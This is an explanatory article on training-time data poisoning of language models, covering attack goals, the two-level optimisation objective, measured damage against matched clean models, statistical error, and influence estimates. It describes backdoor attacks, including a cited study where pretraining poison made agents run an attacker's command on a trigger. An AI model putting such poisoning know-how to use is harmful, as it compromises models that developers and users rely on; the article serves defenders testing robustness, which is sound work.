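# Objectives for training-time attacks on language models: measured damage and proxy signals

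## What a training-time attack is and what optimising one means

A training-time attack interferes with the data, rewards or training process used to produce a language model. Jailbreaks and prompt injections, by contrast, leave the model unchanged and act through the text it receives in use. In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters some training examples (the poison). A developer unknowingly trains on the mixture, and the resulting model (the victim model) behaves differently from one trained only on clean data.

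Researchers run such attacks on their own models to find out how much bad data a model can withstand. They often choose the poison with an automatic search, which tries many candidates and keeps those with the highest score. The score can be measured damage, which is the difference in performance between a model trained on the poisoned data and a matched clean model, trained in the same way but without the poison. Measuring damage takes at least one training run per candidate. The score can instead be a proxy signal, which takes less computation and ought to rise and fall with the damage, such as whether the poison gets past a data filter.

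*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that some researchers use "poisoning" only for tampered data that a victim then trains on, while others include attackers who run the training themselves and hand over a finished model. The review calls the first data poisoning and the second model poisoning. Most of what follows concerns data poisoning, where the developer keeps control of training.

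### Where poison can enter

Developers train a language model in stages, and what an attacker can tamper with differs at each stage. Pretraining teaches the model to predict text from huge scraped corpora, so anyone who can publish on the web has some chance of contributing to it. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions from pairs of prompts and responses. Organisations often gather these pairs from crowdworkers or open-source communities and find them hard to vet, according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). Preference training uses comparisons between responses, either directly or to train a reward model that scores responses. Corrupted comparisons can shift what the model learns to prefer, towards longer answers in one case cited in *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026). In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses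 and receives rewards for them, so an attacker can tamper only with the prompts and the rewards.

### Three goals

An attacker may want to make the model worse in general, change its answers on a chosen subject, or plant a backdoor, which is a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in the input. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) similarly divides poisoning into indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks, but the survey deals mostly with image classifiers, where a targeted attack typically aims at particular test images. The natural target is broader with language models. Fendley's group describe attacks that select every training example on, say, political issues and need no trigger, because an ordinary question on the subject brings out the behaviour.

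Security researchers also distinguish availability violations, in which the system stops working properly for its legitimate users, from integrity violations, in which it goes on working normally while something malicious slips through. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, list data poisoning of generative models under both, and backdoor and targeted poisoning under integrity but not availability. (Backdoor poisoning also appears there under a further heading, privacy compromises.)

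"Performance loss" describes general degradation well but describes a backdoor very poorly. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison, and then turned them into command-line agents using clean data. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks and the unpoisoned one 58.3%, so there was no measured damage on those benchmarks. Yet when a request contained the trigger, in this case an ordinary-looking string that a user's own request might include, the finished agent produced the attacker's command on 92.7% of test prompts.

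That second figure is an attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the victim model shows the behaviour the attacker wanted. Evaluating a backdoor requires this rate and a check on performance without the trigger, since a model that misbehaves on every prompt would also score 100%. It also requires a comparison with the matched clean model, because an unpoisoned model may sometimes show the behaviour too. Hu and colleagues gave the triggered prompts to their clean models and never saw the command, so their baseline is zero and the whole rate is attributable to the poison.

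The right measure for a subject attack depends on what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants wrong answers about chemistry, performance loss on chemistry questions is enough, provided that the evaluation also covers other subjects. If the attacker wants a slant, such as more favourable descriptions of some company, there may be no correct answers to score against, and only an attack success rate can measure the change. Comparing that rate with the clean baseline is then especially important, because an unpoisoned model will sometimes describe the company favourably too.

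### The two-level problem

Whatever the goal, a search for the best poison is an attempt to solve one problem:

maximise Φ(A(D ∪ P)) over all P with |P| ≤ ε|D|

Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes a small model to answer school science questions and wants to know how much worse the model could get if 1% of its training data were bad.

- D is the clean data, here 10,000 questions with correct answers.
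- P is the poison, the examples the attacker contributes. The symbol ∪ means that the developer trains on both sets together.
- ε is the budget, here 0.01. The bars count examples, so P may hold at most 100 of them.
- A is the entire training procedure: the starting model, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and everything else that turns a dataset into a trained model. A(D) is the matched clean model and A(D ∪ P) is the victim.
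- Φ takes a trained model and returns the number that the attacker wants to be high. Here it is the share of 500 test questions that the model gets wrong.

Suppose the clean model gets 20% of questions wrong. Training on one candidate set of poison raises this to 23%, and training on another raises it to 29%. The search keeps the second, whose measured damage is 9 percentage points. Subtracting the clean model's 20% doesn't affect which candidate the search chooses, since it is the same for all of them, but it matters when reporting the result. For a subject attack, Φ could be the share of wrong answers on chemistry alone. For a backdoor, it could be the attack success rate minus a penalty for any loss of performance on ordinary prompts.

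The problem has two levels because A is itself an optimisation. Training looks for the model parameters that minimise the loss, a numerical measure of error, on D ∪ P. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2022) describes this as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower makes the best reply. The attacker leads by choosing P, and the developer replies by training. The attacker can change the model's parameters only through the data, so scoring even one candidate exactly takes a full training run. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) treats the other methods of crafting poison as heuristics for this same problem, and methods that estimate the outcome without retraining have a large literature of their own.

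Neural network training doesn't find an exact minimum, and its result varies with the random seed, so it is safer to treat A as a procedure than as a perfect reply, and to average Φ over several runs. Hu and colleagues trained their main poisoned models with three seeds each. The result also depends on where A stops. In their experiment, the attack success rate was low straight after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the chat format in which the trigger would appear, so defining A as pretraining alone would have made the poison look like a failure. The rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

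Budgets also vary. Lu and colleagues add poison to the clean data, as in the formula. Others replace clean examples with poison, which keeps the training set the same size but removes some good data. In the science example, adding 100 examples to 10,000 gives a poison rate (the share of the training data that is poison) of slightly under 1%, while replacing 100 gives exactly 1%. The difference is trivial at this scale but grows with the budget.

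The choice of Φ deserves the most suspicion. Having the attacker maximise the loss on D ∪ P, the same loss that the developer minimises, simplifies the mathematics, but Lu and colleagues point out that the result need not reflect the poison's influence on test data. A hundred examples that no model could fit would raise the loss on the training set that contains them, but might not change any answers to the 500 test questions.

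### Goal, reward and reported metric

The single symbol Φ covers the goal, the reward and the reported metric, and most of the trouble with attack objectives comes from the differences between them. The goal is what the attacker wants to be true of the victim model in use. The reward is the number the search computes for each candidate. The reported metric is the number the researchers publish after the search. In careful work, these are usually three different quantities.

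Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) distinguish the goal, the reward and the reported metric unusually well in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. (A metagradient is the gradient of a trained model's performance with respect to a choice made before training; the notation Φ(A(·)) follows theirs.) They attacked an image classifier trained on 40,000 images, with 10,000 more set aside for validation and another 10,000 for testing. Their goal was poor performance on newly sampled images that the attacker cannot see. Their reward was the average loss on the validation images, which is smooth, so a gradient method can increase it. Their reported metric was accuracy on the test images, which fell from 92% to 78% after they replaced 2.5% of the training set.

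Because the reward never involved the test images, the drop is decent evidence that the attack reached its goal. The rise in validation loss alone would not have shown whether the damage was general or limited to those 10,000 validation images. Cinà and colleagues describe the same precaution, explaining that an attacker usually can't control the exact inputs the model will later receive, so the attack has to generalise. For a language model, the corresponding precaution is to keep the reward questions, whose answers determine the score during the search, separate from held-out questions that the search never uses.

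The goal and the reward can differ in A too. Engstrom and colleagues modified the training procedure so that small changes in the data had smoother effects on the result, which gave them usable gradients. The finished poison lowered accuracy by 14 points under this modified procedure, but by only about 10 points (from 92.8% to 82.6%) under a standard one. The smaller figure is the more realistic measure of the attack, because a real attacker doesn't control how the victim trains. The distinction between goal and reward also applies to language models, but these numbers don't, since an attacker can adjust pixels by tiny amounts and cannot do that with words.

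The goal and the metric can differ even when an attack involves no search. Hu and colleagues designed their poison in advance and did not optimise it against a score, so their experiment has a goal and a reported metric but no reward. The goal is an agent that actually runs the attacker's command. The metric counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contains the command. To check the metric against the goal, they had a second language model judge whether the counted commands would work as written, and for the ordinary-looking trigger it judged that 98.5% would. They defend counting the best of 32 attempts by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times. The success rate per attempt, which they also report and which can't be higher, is a better measure of the risk in a single use.

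A proxy signal always serves as the reward. Measured damage can be the reward, the reported metric or both. If it is both, the first thing to ask is whether the same questions were used for each.

### Why defenders optimise attacks

People who want robust models try to make poisoning attacks stronger because a defender wants to know the maximum in the formula over all P within the budget, and any particular P gives only a lower bound on it. A weak attack gives a low bound, which is easy to mistake for a strong defence.

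The image experiment shows how much a weak attack can underestimate the damage from poisoned data. Engstrom and colleagues poisoned 2.5% of the training data and reduced a classifier's accuracy by 14 points. They also ran the strongest earlier attack they knew of, which searches less effectively, against the same kind of classifier. With the same budget and the same requirement that poisoned images be valid images, it reduced accuracy by less than one point. (Its inventors had reported larger drops without that requirement.) A developer who relied on the earlier attack would have concluded that 2.5% of bad data hardly matters.

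Work on poisoning has long raised this worry. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) warned that defences tested only against basic attacks "might give a false sense of security". *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) proposed a defence that did extremely well against attackers who knew nothing of it. The researchers conceded that most changes to the training procedure, even a different learning rate, would do so too, because the attacker had prepared the poison on a surrogate model trained in another way. Success against such an attacker is therefore very little evidence about the defence. Defences need to be tested against adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) still listed the scarcity of adaptive poisoning attacks as a reason why knowledge of the limits of defences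 was narrow.

Researchers who study attacks through a model's inputs have more experience with this. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, although the defenders had tried to test them with attacks adapted to each defence. Testing against fixed attacks persisted, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) criticises evaluations of prompt injection defences for relying on it.

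Evaluators often give the attacker more knowledge than a real one would have. Cinà and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always realistic to assume the attacker has complete knowledge of the data and the model, but they think the assumption is particularly helpful for evaluating defences because it allows a worst-case analysis.

Even with optimisation, the result is still a lower bound and not the maximum. A search may find nothing because it had a poor reward, too little computing power or a bad starting point. Tramèr and colleagues went further and concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since each defence they broke needed an attack tuned to it by hand. They were writing about attacks on inputs, not training data, and about the methods of 2020, so it would be a stretch to apply their conclusion directly to automatic searches for poison, but it is still a good reason not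 to treat a failed search as proof of robustness.

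## Measuring the damage directly

Let M be accuracy, or any other score where higher is better. Measured damage is then

M(A(D)) − M(A(D ∪ P))

which is the matched clean model's score minus the victim's. For a measure of error, such as loss, the two terms swap places. Both models need the same starting parameters, training length, learning-rate schedule, test prompts and scoring code, so that nothing systematic separates them except the poison.

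### Baselines that mislead

Measuring a poison's damage requires comparing the victim with a matched model trained on clean data, although training that model takes as much compute as training the victim. Comparing the victim with the model before training can hide the damage. Suppose a small model answers 50% of science questions correctly, and fine-tuning raises this to 60% on clean data but 57% on poisoned data. The victim is 7 points better than the starting model, so the poison looks harmless or even helpful, but the victim is 3 points worse than the matched clean model. Comparing with the starting model can also overstate the damage. Fine-tuning on science alone may make a model worse at history, and a researcher without a clean model would blame the poison for that.

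A published score is no better as a baseline. Its producers used their own prompt format and their own method of extracting answers from the model's text, and Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, lists both among the choices that add noise to a score. The score also depends on exactly when training stopped. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, evaluated the last 30 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) of models with 1 billion parameters. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy varied over a range of 1.7 points with no change in the training recipe. Comparing a poisoned model with a published score would therefore not reveal a poisoning effect of that size.

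### Harmless filler

Even a matched clean model leaves an ambiguity about quantity. The victim has trained on extra text or, if the number of training tokens is fixed, on less clean text. Either could change its performance whatever the poison contained. To find out, researchers can train a third model on D ∪ F, where F is filler: harmless text in the same amount and format as the poison. The damage then splits into two parts:

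M(A(D)) − M(A(D ∪ P)) = [M(A(D)) − M(A(D ∪ F))] + [M(A(D ∪ F)) − M(A(D ∪ P))]

If the clean model scores 60%, the filler model 59% and the victim 57%, then 1 point of the 3-point drop comes from adding any data, and the other 2 come from the poison's content.

The split depends on what counts as harmless filler. If the poison consists of science questions with wrong answers, the filler could be the same questions with right answers, which isolates the effect of the errors. But that filler also teaches science, so the filler model may well outperform the clean model and make the first bracket negative. Cooking recipes of the same length would avoid this, but they would differ from the poison in subject as well as in truth. For a backdoor, the natural filler keeps the trigger and pairs it with an ordinary response. Because no single choice is correct, researchers who use a filler control need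 to report what the filler was.

### Accuracy, loss and graded answers

Accuracy is easy to interpret, and it measures the harm itself if the harm is wrong answers. But it misses any damage that doesn't turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose the clean model gives the correct option a probability of 0.9 and the victim gives it 0.6. Both models still choose it, so accuracy stays the same, but the loss on that option, −ln p, rises from 0.11 to 0.51. Loss also takes less compute than accuracy on open questions, since the model only has to assign a probability to a given answer rather than write one.

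Heineman's group measured how much replacing a benchmark's usual score with bits per byte (the loss on the correct answer divided by the answer's length) improves the benchmark's ratio of signal to noise. The signal is the spread of scores across different models, and the noise is the fluctuation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints. The ratio rose from 10.0 to 31.5 for the average of 30 benchmarks. It rose from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on the programming benchmark MBPP.

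Heineman and colleagues also tested whether a better ratio leads to better decisions. They took pairs of models with 150 million parameters, trained on different corpora, and checked how often the two corpora ranked the same way at 1 billion parameters. With the usual score on GSM8K, the rankings matched 46.0% of the time, slightly below chance. With bits per byte, they matched 76.7% of the time. On the 30-benchmark average, switching to bits per byte raised the figure from 77.0% to 83.7%. The models in these pairs differ in their training data, as a victim and its clean model do, but a small dose of poison will usually change the data much less than a switch of corpus does.

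Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Researchers usually compute it on ordinary text, so it needs no questions or answer key. It is also the least direct measure of most harms. A model could lose much of its chemistry knowledge while its perplexity on web pages barely changed, because few of them mention chemistry. Its perplexity could also rise because it has become slightly less certain of people's wording, without it getting any more answers wrong.

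At the other end, the victim writes free answers and a person or a second model grades them. This is often the only way to measure bad advice or a slant, but it is the most expensive option, and the grader makes mistakes. At a minimum, the same grader should mark both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Each graded answer can yield more information than a right-or-wrong result. Wang complains that evaluations of long, difficult tasks yield only a single bit, right or wrong, after a lot of work, and suggests that smaller and harder tests will need to extract more from each question. Wang measured noise only in right-or-wrong evaluations, though, so it is unclear how well those measurements apply to grades.

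For most attacks meant to make a model answer incorrectly, it is probably best to use loss on the correct answers as the reward during a search and to report accuracy or graded answers. Loss on general text is a poor substitute unless the attacker wants to make the model worse overall.

### How perplexity rises with the poison rate

General degradation was what interested Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*. They wanted to know how it grows with the poison rate ε, and measured it as

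Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the matched clean model) − 1

with both perplexities taken on clean text held out from training. A Δ of 0.02 means that perplexity is 2% higher than it would have been without the poison. When Δ is small, it nearly equals the difference between the two models' losses.

They pretrained models of about 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of scraped web pages, with budgets of 8.7 to 39.9 billion tokens. The poison was short chats in which the user's message was a fixed trigger and the reply was either random characters or the opening of an English document translated into French. They kept every clean document and inserted chats at random positions until the poison made up the chosen share of tokens. They compared each poisoned model, at the same point in training, with a clean model that had the same architecture, token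 budget and schedule. They did not measure whether the trigger worked.

The results roughly followed a power law:

Δ(ε) ≈ C ε^a

On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope a and a height set by C. The exponent a has a large effect on any extrapolation. Suppose a laboratory measures a Δ of 10% at a poison rate of 10% and wants to predict Δ at a rate of 1%. The prediction is 1% if a is 1, 0.1% if a is 2, and about 3.2% if a is 0.5.

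A simple argument suggests that a should be 2. Take a model with a single parameter x and a clean loss of ½hx², which is lowest at x = 0. Poison at rate ε adds εg to the gradient, so training settles where the clean and poison gradients cancel, at x = −εg/h. The clean loss there is ε²g²/(2h) above its minimum, so doubling the poison rate moves the parameter twice as far and quadruples the damage. Halder and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of parameters, if the losses are smooth enough and training reaches a proper minimum. Their fitted exponents were not whole numbers, so at least one of those conditions must fail in real pretraining.

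Their explanation is that pretraining stops early. It settles quickly in directions where the loss curves steeply and slowly where the loss is nearly flat. As the training time T grows, the clean error still to be removed shrinks like T^(−β), while the poison's influence, which builds up in the flat directions, grows like T^γ. This produces one contribution to the damage of order εT^(γ−β) and another of order ε²T^(2γ). The two are equal when T is proportional to ε^(−1/(β+γ)), and substituting that value gives

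a = 2β/(β + γ)

For example, a is 4/3 when β = 1 and γ = ½. The argument requires very many nearly flat directions, and they found numerical evidence for these in one model of 168 million parameters. It also assumes that the training runs happened to be about as long as the balance point requires. They call the link to language models a modelling hypothesis, which seems right. The power law was measured, so it doesn't depend on the explanation.

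The fitted line moves as training continues. In the model with 774 million parameters, both slope and height drifted systematically between checkpoints, and at the end of the standard token budget both were greater in larger models. According to the theory, the exponent starts near 1, then falls with further training in small models and rises in large ones. A curve fitted at one training length is therefore a poor guide to a model that a developer has over-trained on many more tokens. It is also a poor guide to much lower poison rates. In a simplified regression model that Halder and colleagues could solve exactly, the exponent was 1 when data were plentiful relative to the number of parameters and 0.5 when they were not, all else equal. They warn that the law they observed need not hold for arbitrarily small ε.

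Halder and colleagues also describe no filler control. Because the token budgets matched, a victim at a 9% poison rate had read about 9% less clean text than its counterpart, and some of Δ must come from that. This matters most for the French replies, which are perfectly good text in another language. Nor do they describe repeating runs with different random seeds. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, a study of small language models, estimated in 2026 that loss varies between repeated runs with a standard deviation of 0.0036 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). If that figure applied here, the difference between one clean run and one poisoned run would have a standard error of 0.0036 × √2, or about 0.005, and a Δ below 1% would be hard to tell from chance. The trend across many poison rates is much stronger evidence than any single point. But if one clean run serves as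 the baseline for several rates, its error shifts all their Δ values together, which distorts the lowest values most and so tilts the fitted slope.

### How many questions and how many runs

Random variation is a greater problem for accuracy. Suppose the matched clean model answers 60% of 500 questions correctly and the victim answers 57%. If the two scores came from separate samples of questions, the standard error of the difference (the typical size of its chance error) would be

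√(0.60 × 0.40/500 + 0.57 × 0.43/500) ≈ 0.031

or 3.1 points. By convention, a difference has to be about twice its standard error before researchers treat it as more than chance, and this one is slightly smaller than its standard error.

But both models answered the same questions, and most of the variation in that calculation comes from some questions being harder than others, which affects both models alike. A paired comparison removes it by looking at the difference on each question. Suppose 51 answers, about 10%, changed: 33 from right to wrong and 18 from wrong to right. That is a net loss of 15 answers, or 3 points. The standard error is now

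√((0.102 − 0.03²)/500) ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 points, and the drop is 2.1 times as large. No extra computing went into this, only a record of which questions each model got right.

The 10% figure is a fairly generous assumption. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that on many benchmarks the variance of the paired difference is close to p(1 − p), where p is a model's accuracy. At 60% accuracy on 500 questions, this gives a standard error of 2.2 points, which corresponds to about 24% of answers changing. A victim and its clean counterpart should be more alike than two arbitrary models, but the researcher has to count the changed answers to confirm this.

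Many of the changes are due to random sampling, which can make a model answer the same question differently on two attempts. Averaging several attempts per question reduces this noise. For HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 questions, Wang calculates that typical models must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. Wang also compares results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, for two models trained from the same checkpoint. The paired difference was 1.7 standard errors with one attempt per task, and 3.5 after averaging the results over five consecutive checkpoints.

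None of this accounts for the random seed of the training run, which sets the order of the data and often some of the initial parameters. Suppose that changing the seed alone makes accuracy on the 500 questions vary with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The clean model and the victim each contribute that variation, so the standard error becomes

√(1.4² + 1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.6 points

and a 3-point drop is again unremarkable. With R runs in each arm of the experiment, the two run terms shrink to 1.5²/R each. With more questions, the first term shrinks too. The resulting standard errors, in points, are:

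| Runs per arm | 500 questions | 2,000 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

With one run per arm, increasing the number of questions from 500 to 2,000 helps little. Increasing the runs to five per arm helps much more, but with 500 questions a 3-point drop is still only about 1.8 standard errors. Five runs per arm with 2,000 questions would be enough to detect the drop. If the researcher only wants to know whether the poison lowers accuracy on these particular 500 questions, the error from sampling questions no longer counts, and five runs per arm give a standard error of 0.95 points, less than a third of the drop. One run per arm gives a standard error of 2.1 points, which is still too large.

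These sums assume that the questions are independent draws from a larger pool, that the runs are independent of one another, that the poison doesn't make training more erratic, and that variation between questions is separate from variation between runs. The last assumption is slightly wrong because answers that flip by chance from run to run enter both terms, so the table somewhat overstates the error, which is the safe direction. Questions that share a passage violate the first assumption, so a set of 500 that includes them gives less information than 500 independent questions. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* cautions that errors may be correlated when different configurations share the same stream of data, and that two seeds are too few to tell. Using the same seeds in both arms may therefore make the comparison more precise, but researchers should check this before relying on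 it. Those who estimate the 1.5 points from the same ten runs should require about 2.3 standard errors rather than 2, because the estimate is uncertain.

Researchers disagree about whether the calculation should include seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) argues that the error bar should reflect variation between training runs. Its researchers fine-tuned a model repeatedly, changing only the seed, and found that the variance between runs was roughly twice the sampling variance that people usually quote. They had been reporting differences smaller than they could measure. Wang objects to treating variation between seeds as the standard, because a seed can produce a model that is actually better or worse. In Wang's data, pairs of models that differed only in their seed were significantly different on the Natural Questions benchmark more often than chance would explain.

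That result is a reason to do more training runs in poisoning experiments. Wang is right that the two models differ, but a researcher who had poisoned one of them would have attributed the difference to the poison. A claim that a poison causes damage is about the data, so it has to hold across seeds, while a claim about two particular models needs only enough questions.

When repeated runs would take too much compute, the final checkpoints of a single run can partly substitute for them. Heineman's group trained ten models with different initial parameters and ten with different data orders, and found that the noisiest benchmarks across those runs were largely the ones that fluctuated most over the final checkpoints of one run. Scoring checkpoints takes little extra compute, so their scores can be used to identify benchmarks to avoid. Averaging checkpoint scores also increased how often small-model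 results identified the better corpus, from 68.9% to 71.3% on the 30-benchmark average. Checkpoints can't replace additional seeds, because an unlucky seed affects every checkpoint in its run.

In the same study, a selection of 16 subjects from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, had a better signal-to-noise ratio than the whole test, so adding questions doesn't always help. Of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors, half were also among the 20 with the worst ratios. For a poisoning experiment, it makes sense to drop faulty questions and questions that the clean model never gets right, since the latter can't reveal damage. Researchers should make this selection using only clean models, before they see how any victim performs.

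Averages over runs can also hide what an attack does. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) imagine two training examples. Removing one always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, and removing the other raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. The mean effects are identical, but a developer who trains once will almost certainly notice only the first. Likewise, poison that lowers accuracy by 3 points in every run does the same average damage as poison that lowers it by 30 points in one run out of ten, but the risks are very different, so it is better to report the result of every run.

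### The cost of one number

Using measured damage as a reward therefore takes a lot of compute. In the experiments by Halder and colleagues, the largest model was scheduled to train for 304,031 optimisation steps, and each complete run supplies one point on its curve. The same clean runs can be used for every candidate, but each candidate needs its own poisoned runs. Searching through 200 sets of poison with five runs each takes 1,000 poisoned runs, plus five clean ones. With one run each, the search takes 200 poisoned runs, but the winning set's score will be partly due to luck.

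Each result also measures the combined effect of all the poison. If 100 examples together lower the score by 3 points, the result doesn't show which ones were responsible. Removing a single example and retraining would in principle reveal its share, but the average share is only 0.03 points. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a change that small would take about 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without, even on a fixed set of questions. Panda and colleagues estimate that measuring one subset's influence by brute force takes hundreds of retrainings with it and hundreds without. Most searches for poison therefore rely on estimates that avoid retraining for every candidate.

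## Estimating damage without retraining for every candidate

### One score for a whole dataset

The most direct reward is a single score for a whole set of poison, which the search gets by training a model on the set and testing that model. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of reward for a benign purpose. Its system, SEAL, teaches a language model to write its own updates, called self-edits. In practice, a self-edit consists of training data and training settings, according to the follow-up study *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026).

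In one experiment, the model saw a few worked examples of a task and wrote 15 self-edits for it. Zweiger's group applied each self-edit separately, which gave 15 updated models, and tested each model on a held-out example from the same task. They then reinforced only the self-edits whose models answered correctly. On tasks not used in this training, 72.5% of the self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before the reinforcement. Without any update, the model answered none of these tasks correctly.

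SEAL's loop needs only a score for the updated model, which could be measured damage, a grader's mark or any other number. The loop is computationally feasible because each update is small. Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, judged direct scoring intractable for their experiments, some of which trained a model on almost 100,000 generated texts before each reward. They estimate that the computation could in principle be thousands of times greater than in ordinary reinforcement learning for language models.

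Much of the waste comes from giving many texts a single score. Suppose a generator writes 1,024 texts, a model trains on all of them, and the model's loss goes up. Every text receives the same credit, including the ones that did nothing or helped the model. If the texts contribute equally and independently, each accounts for only 1/1,024 of the variance in the score, so training the generator to favor the kinds of text that matter takes a very large number of datasets. A separate score for every text would provide far more information from one training run.

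### Influence estimates

An influence estimate provides such a score by approximating how a trained model would change if one training example had slightly more or less weight. The idea comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang adapted it to deep learning in 2017.

Take a model with parameters θ that minimise the average loss on N training examples. Now give one example, z, a small extra weight u. The parameters that minimise the new total differ from the old ones by approximately

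−u H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. For any smooth measure f of the model, such as its loss on the reward questions, the change in f is then approximately u × I(z), with

I(z) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) is the example's push on the parameters, H⁻¹ converts that push into a change in the parameters, and ∇f converts the parameter change into a change in f. The one-parameter model in the previous section, which settled at −εg/h under poison with gradient g, is a case of this formula with 1/h in place of H⁻¹.

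Adding a new example to the training set amounts to setting u to 1/N. If N is 10,000 and a candidate has an influence of 20 on the loss, the formula predicts that adding it will raise the loss by 0.002, and adding 100 similar candidates will raise it by 0.2. This method is attractive because it needs only one trained model, and each further candidate requires computing one gradient instead of training again.

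The Hessian matters because the same gradient moves parameters much further in directions where the loss has low curvature. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the loss has a curvature of 100 along the first and 1 along the second. Suppose also that f rises equally with both, so ∇f = (1, 1), and a candidate's gradient is (−3, 1). Without the Hessian, the estimate is −(−3 + 1) = 2, so the candidate appears to raise f. With the Hessian, it is −(−3/100 + 1/1) = −0.97, so the candidate lowers f. The signs differ because the first estimate ignores the high curvature that keeps the first parameter from moving far.

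For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries, so researchers approximate it, often with EK-FAC, which breaks the matrix into small factors for each layer. They usually add a damping constant λ to the curvature, so that a direction with curvature h contributes 1/(h + λ) instead of 1/h. Without damping, an almost flat direction would dominate the estimate.

Damping leaves a more basic problem unsolved. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the formula assumes the model is at a true minimum of the loss, where the Hessian has positive curvature in every direction. Neural networks often have flat or negatively curved directions, and developers rarely train them to convergence. Halder's group attributed their perplexity results to the same fact. In flat directions, the undamped formula calculates how far a parameter would eventually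 move, which can be much further than it moves in a real training run. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that, with the usual repairs, the estimate no longer approximates the effect of removing an example and retraining.

A simpler estimate asks only about the next step. If training takes one step of ordinary gradient descent on z with learning rate η, the change in f is approximately

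−η ∇f · ∇L(z)

This is a dot product of two gradients. If training on z moves the parameters in a direction that also raises f, the product is positive. Up to the factor η, it is the influence formula without the Hessian. It can get the sign wrong over a long run, as in the two-parameter example, but including an approximate Hessian may not be much better. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) found that simple first-order approximations matched or outperformed standard influence functions at tracing unintended behaviour to training data, and ran more than 20 times faster.

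### How well the estimates predict retraining

Only experiments can show whether any of these estimates predicts the effect of actually changing the data and retraining, and for language models the evidence from 2026 is discouraging.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested it on abstention, a model's tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four open-weight models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. For f, they used the average log-probability of suitable replies to 300 target questions. They ranked the fine-tuning examples by influence on f, took the top and bottom 2.5%, and retrained with the selected examples either counted twice or deleted. They kept the data order the same in every run and used random selections of the same size as a control.

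Neither intervention reliably changed abstention in the predicted direction. Effects appeared and disappeared during training, and some were the opposite of what was predicted. Luo and colleagues also found no consistent relation between the size of the weights and the size of the effect. Their results were similar for refusals of harmful requests. Doubling the weight of examples that should have strengthened refusal lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on HarmBench, a refusal benchmark, from 0.841 to 0.816. Doubling the weight of examples that should have weakened refusal raised the score from 0.841 to 0.863. Both changes are in the wrong direction, though they could well be noise.

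The formula's failure to predict the effect of counting 2.5% of the data twice matters to anyone using it to search for poison, because both double-counting and poisoning are finite changes to the data. The failure arguably doesn't contradict the formula itself, which applies to infinitesimal changes.

The influence estimates helped to locate examples worth changing, even though they did not predict the effect of giving the original examples more or less weight. When Luo and colleagues kept the prompts of the selected examples and replaced the responses with abstentions, the models abstained much more often, and the effect was substantially larger than with randomly chosen examples. The advantage over random selection wasn't uniform. When they rewrote responses to discourage refusal, random selection lowered the score on one benchmark, WJB-Harmful, to 0.346, almost as far as the better influence-based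 selection (0.334) and further than the other (0.471).

Rosser and Lee (2026), in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, used many attribution methods to find the training examples behind broad habits that OLMo models show after fine-tuning, such as bold formatting and giving both sides of an issue. Filtering out those examples and retraining often had very little effect. A commenter on their post attempted a quick replication in which removing the bold formatting from the right data did help, but it failed to reproduce the original difference between the models before and after fine-tuning, so it is weak evidence.

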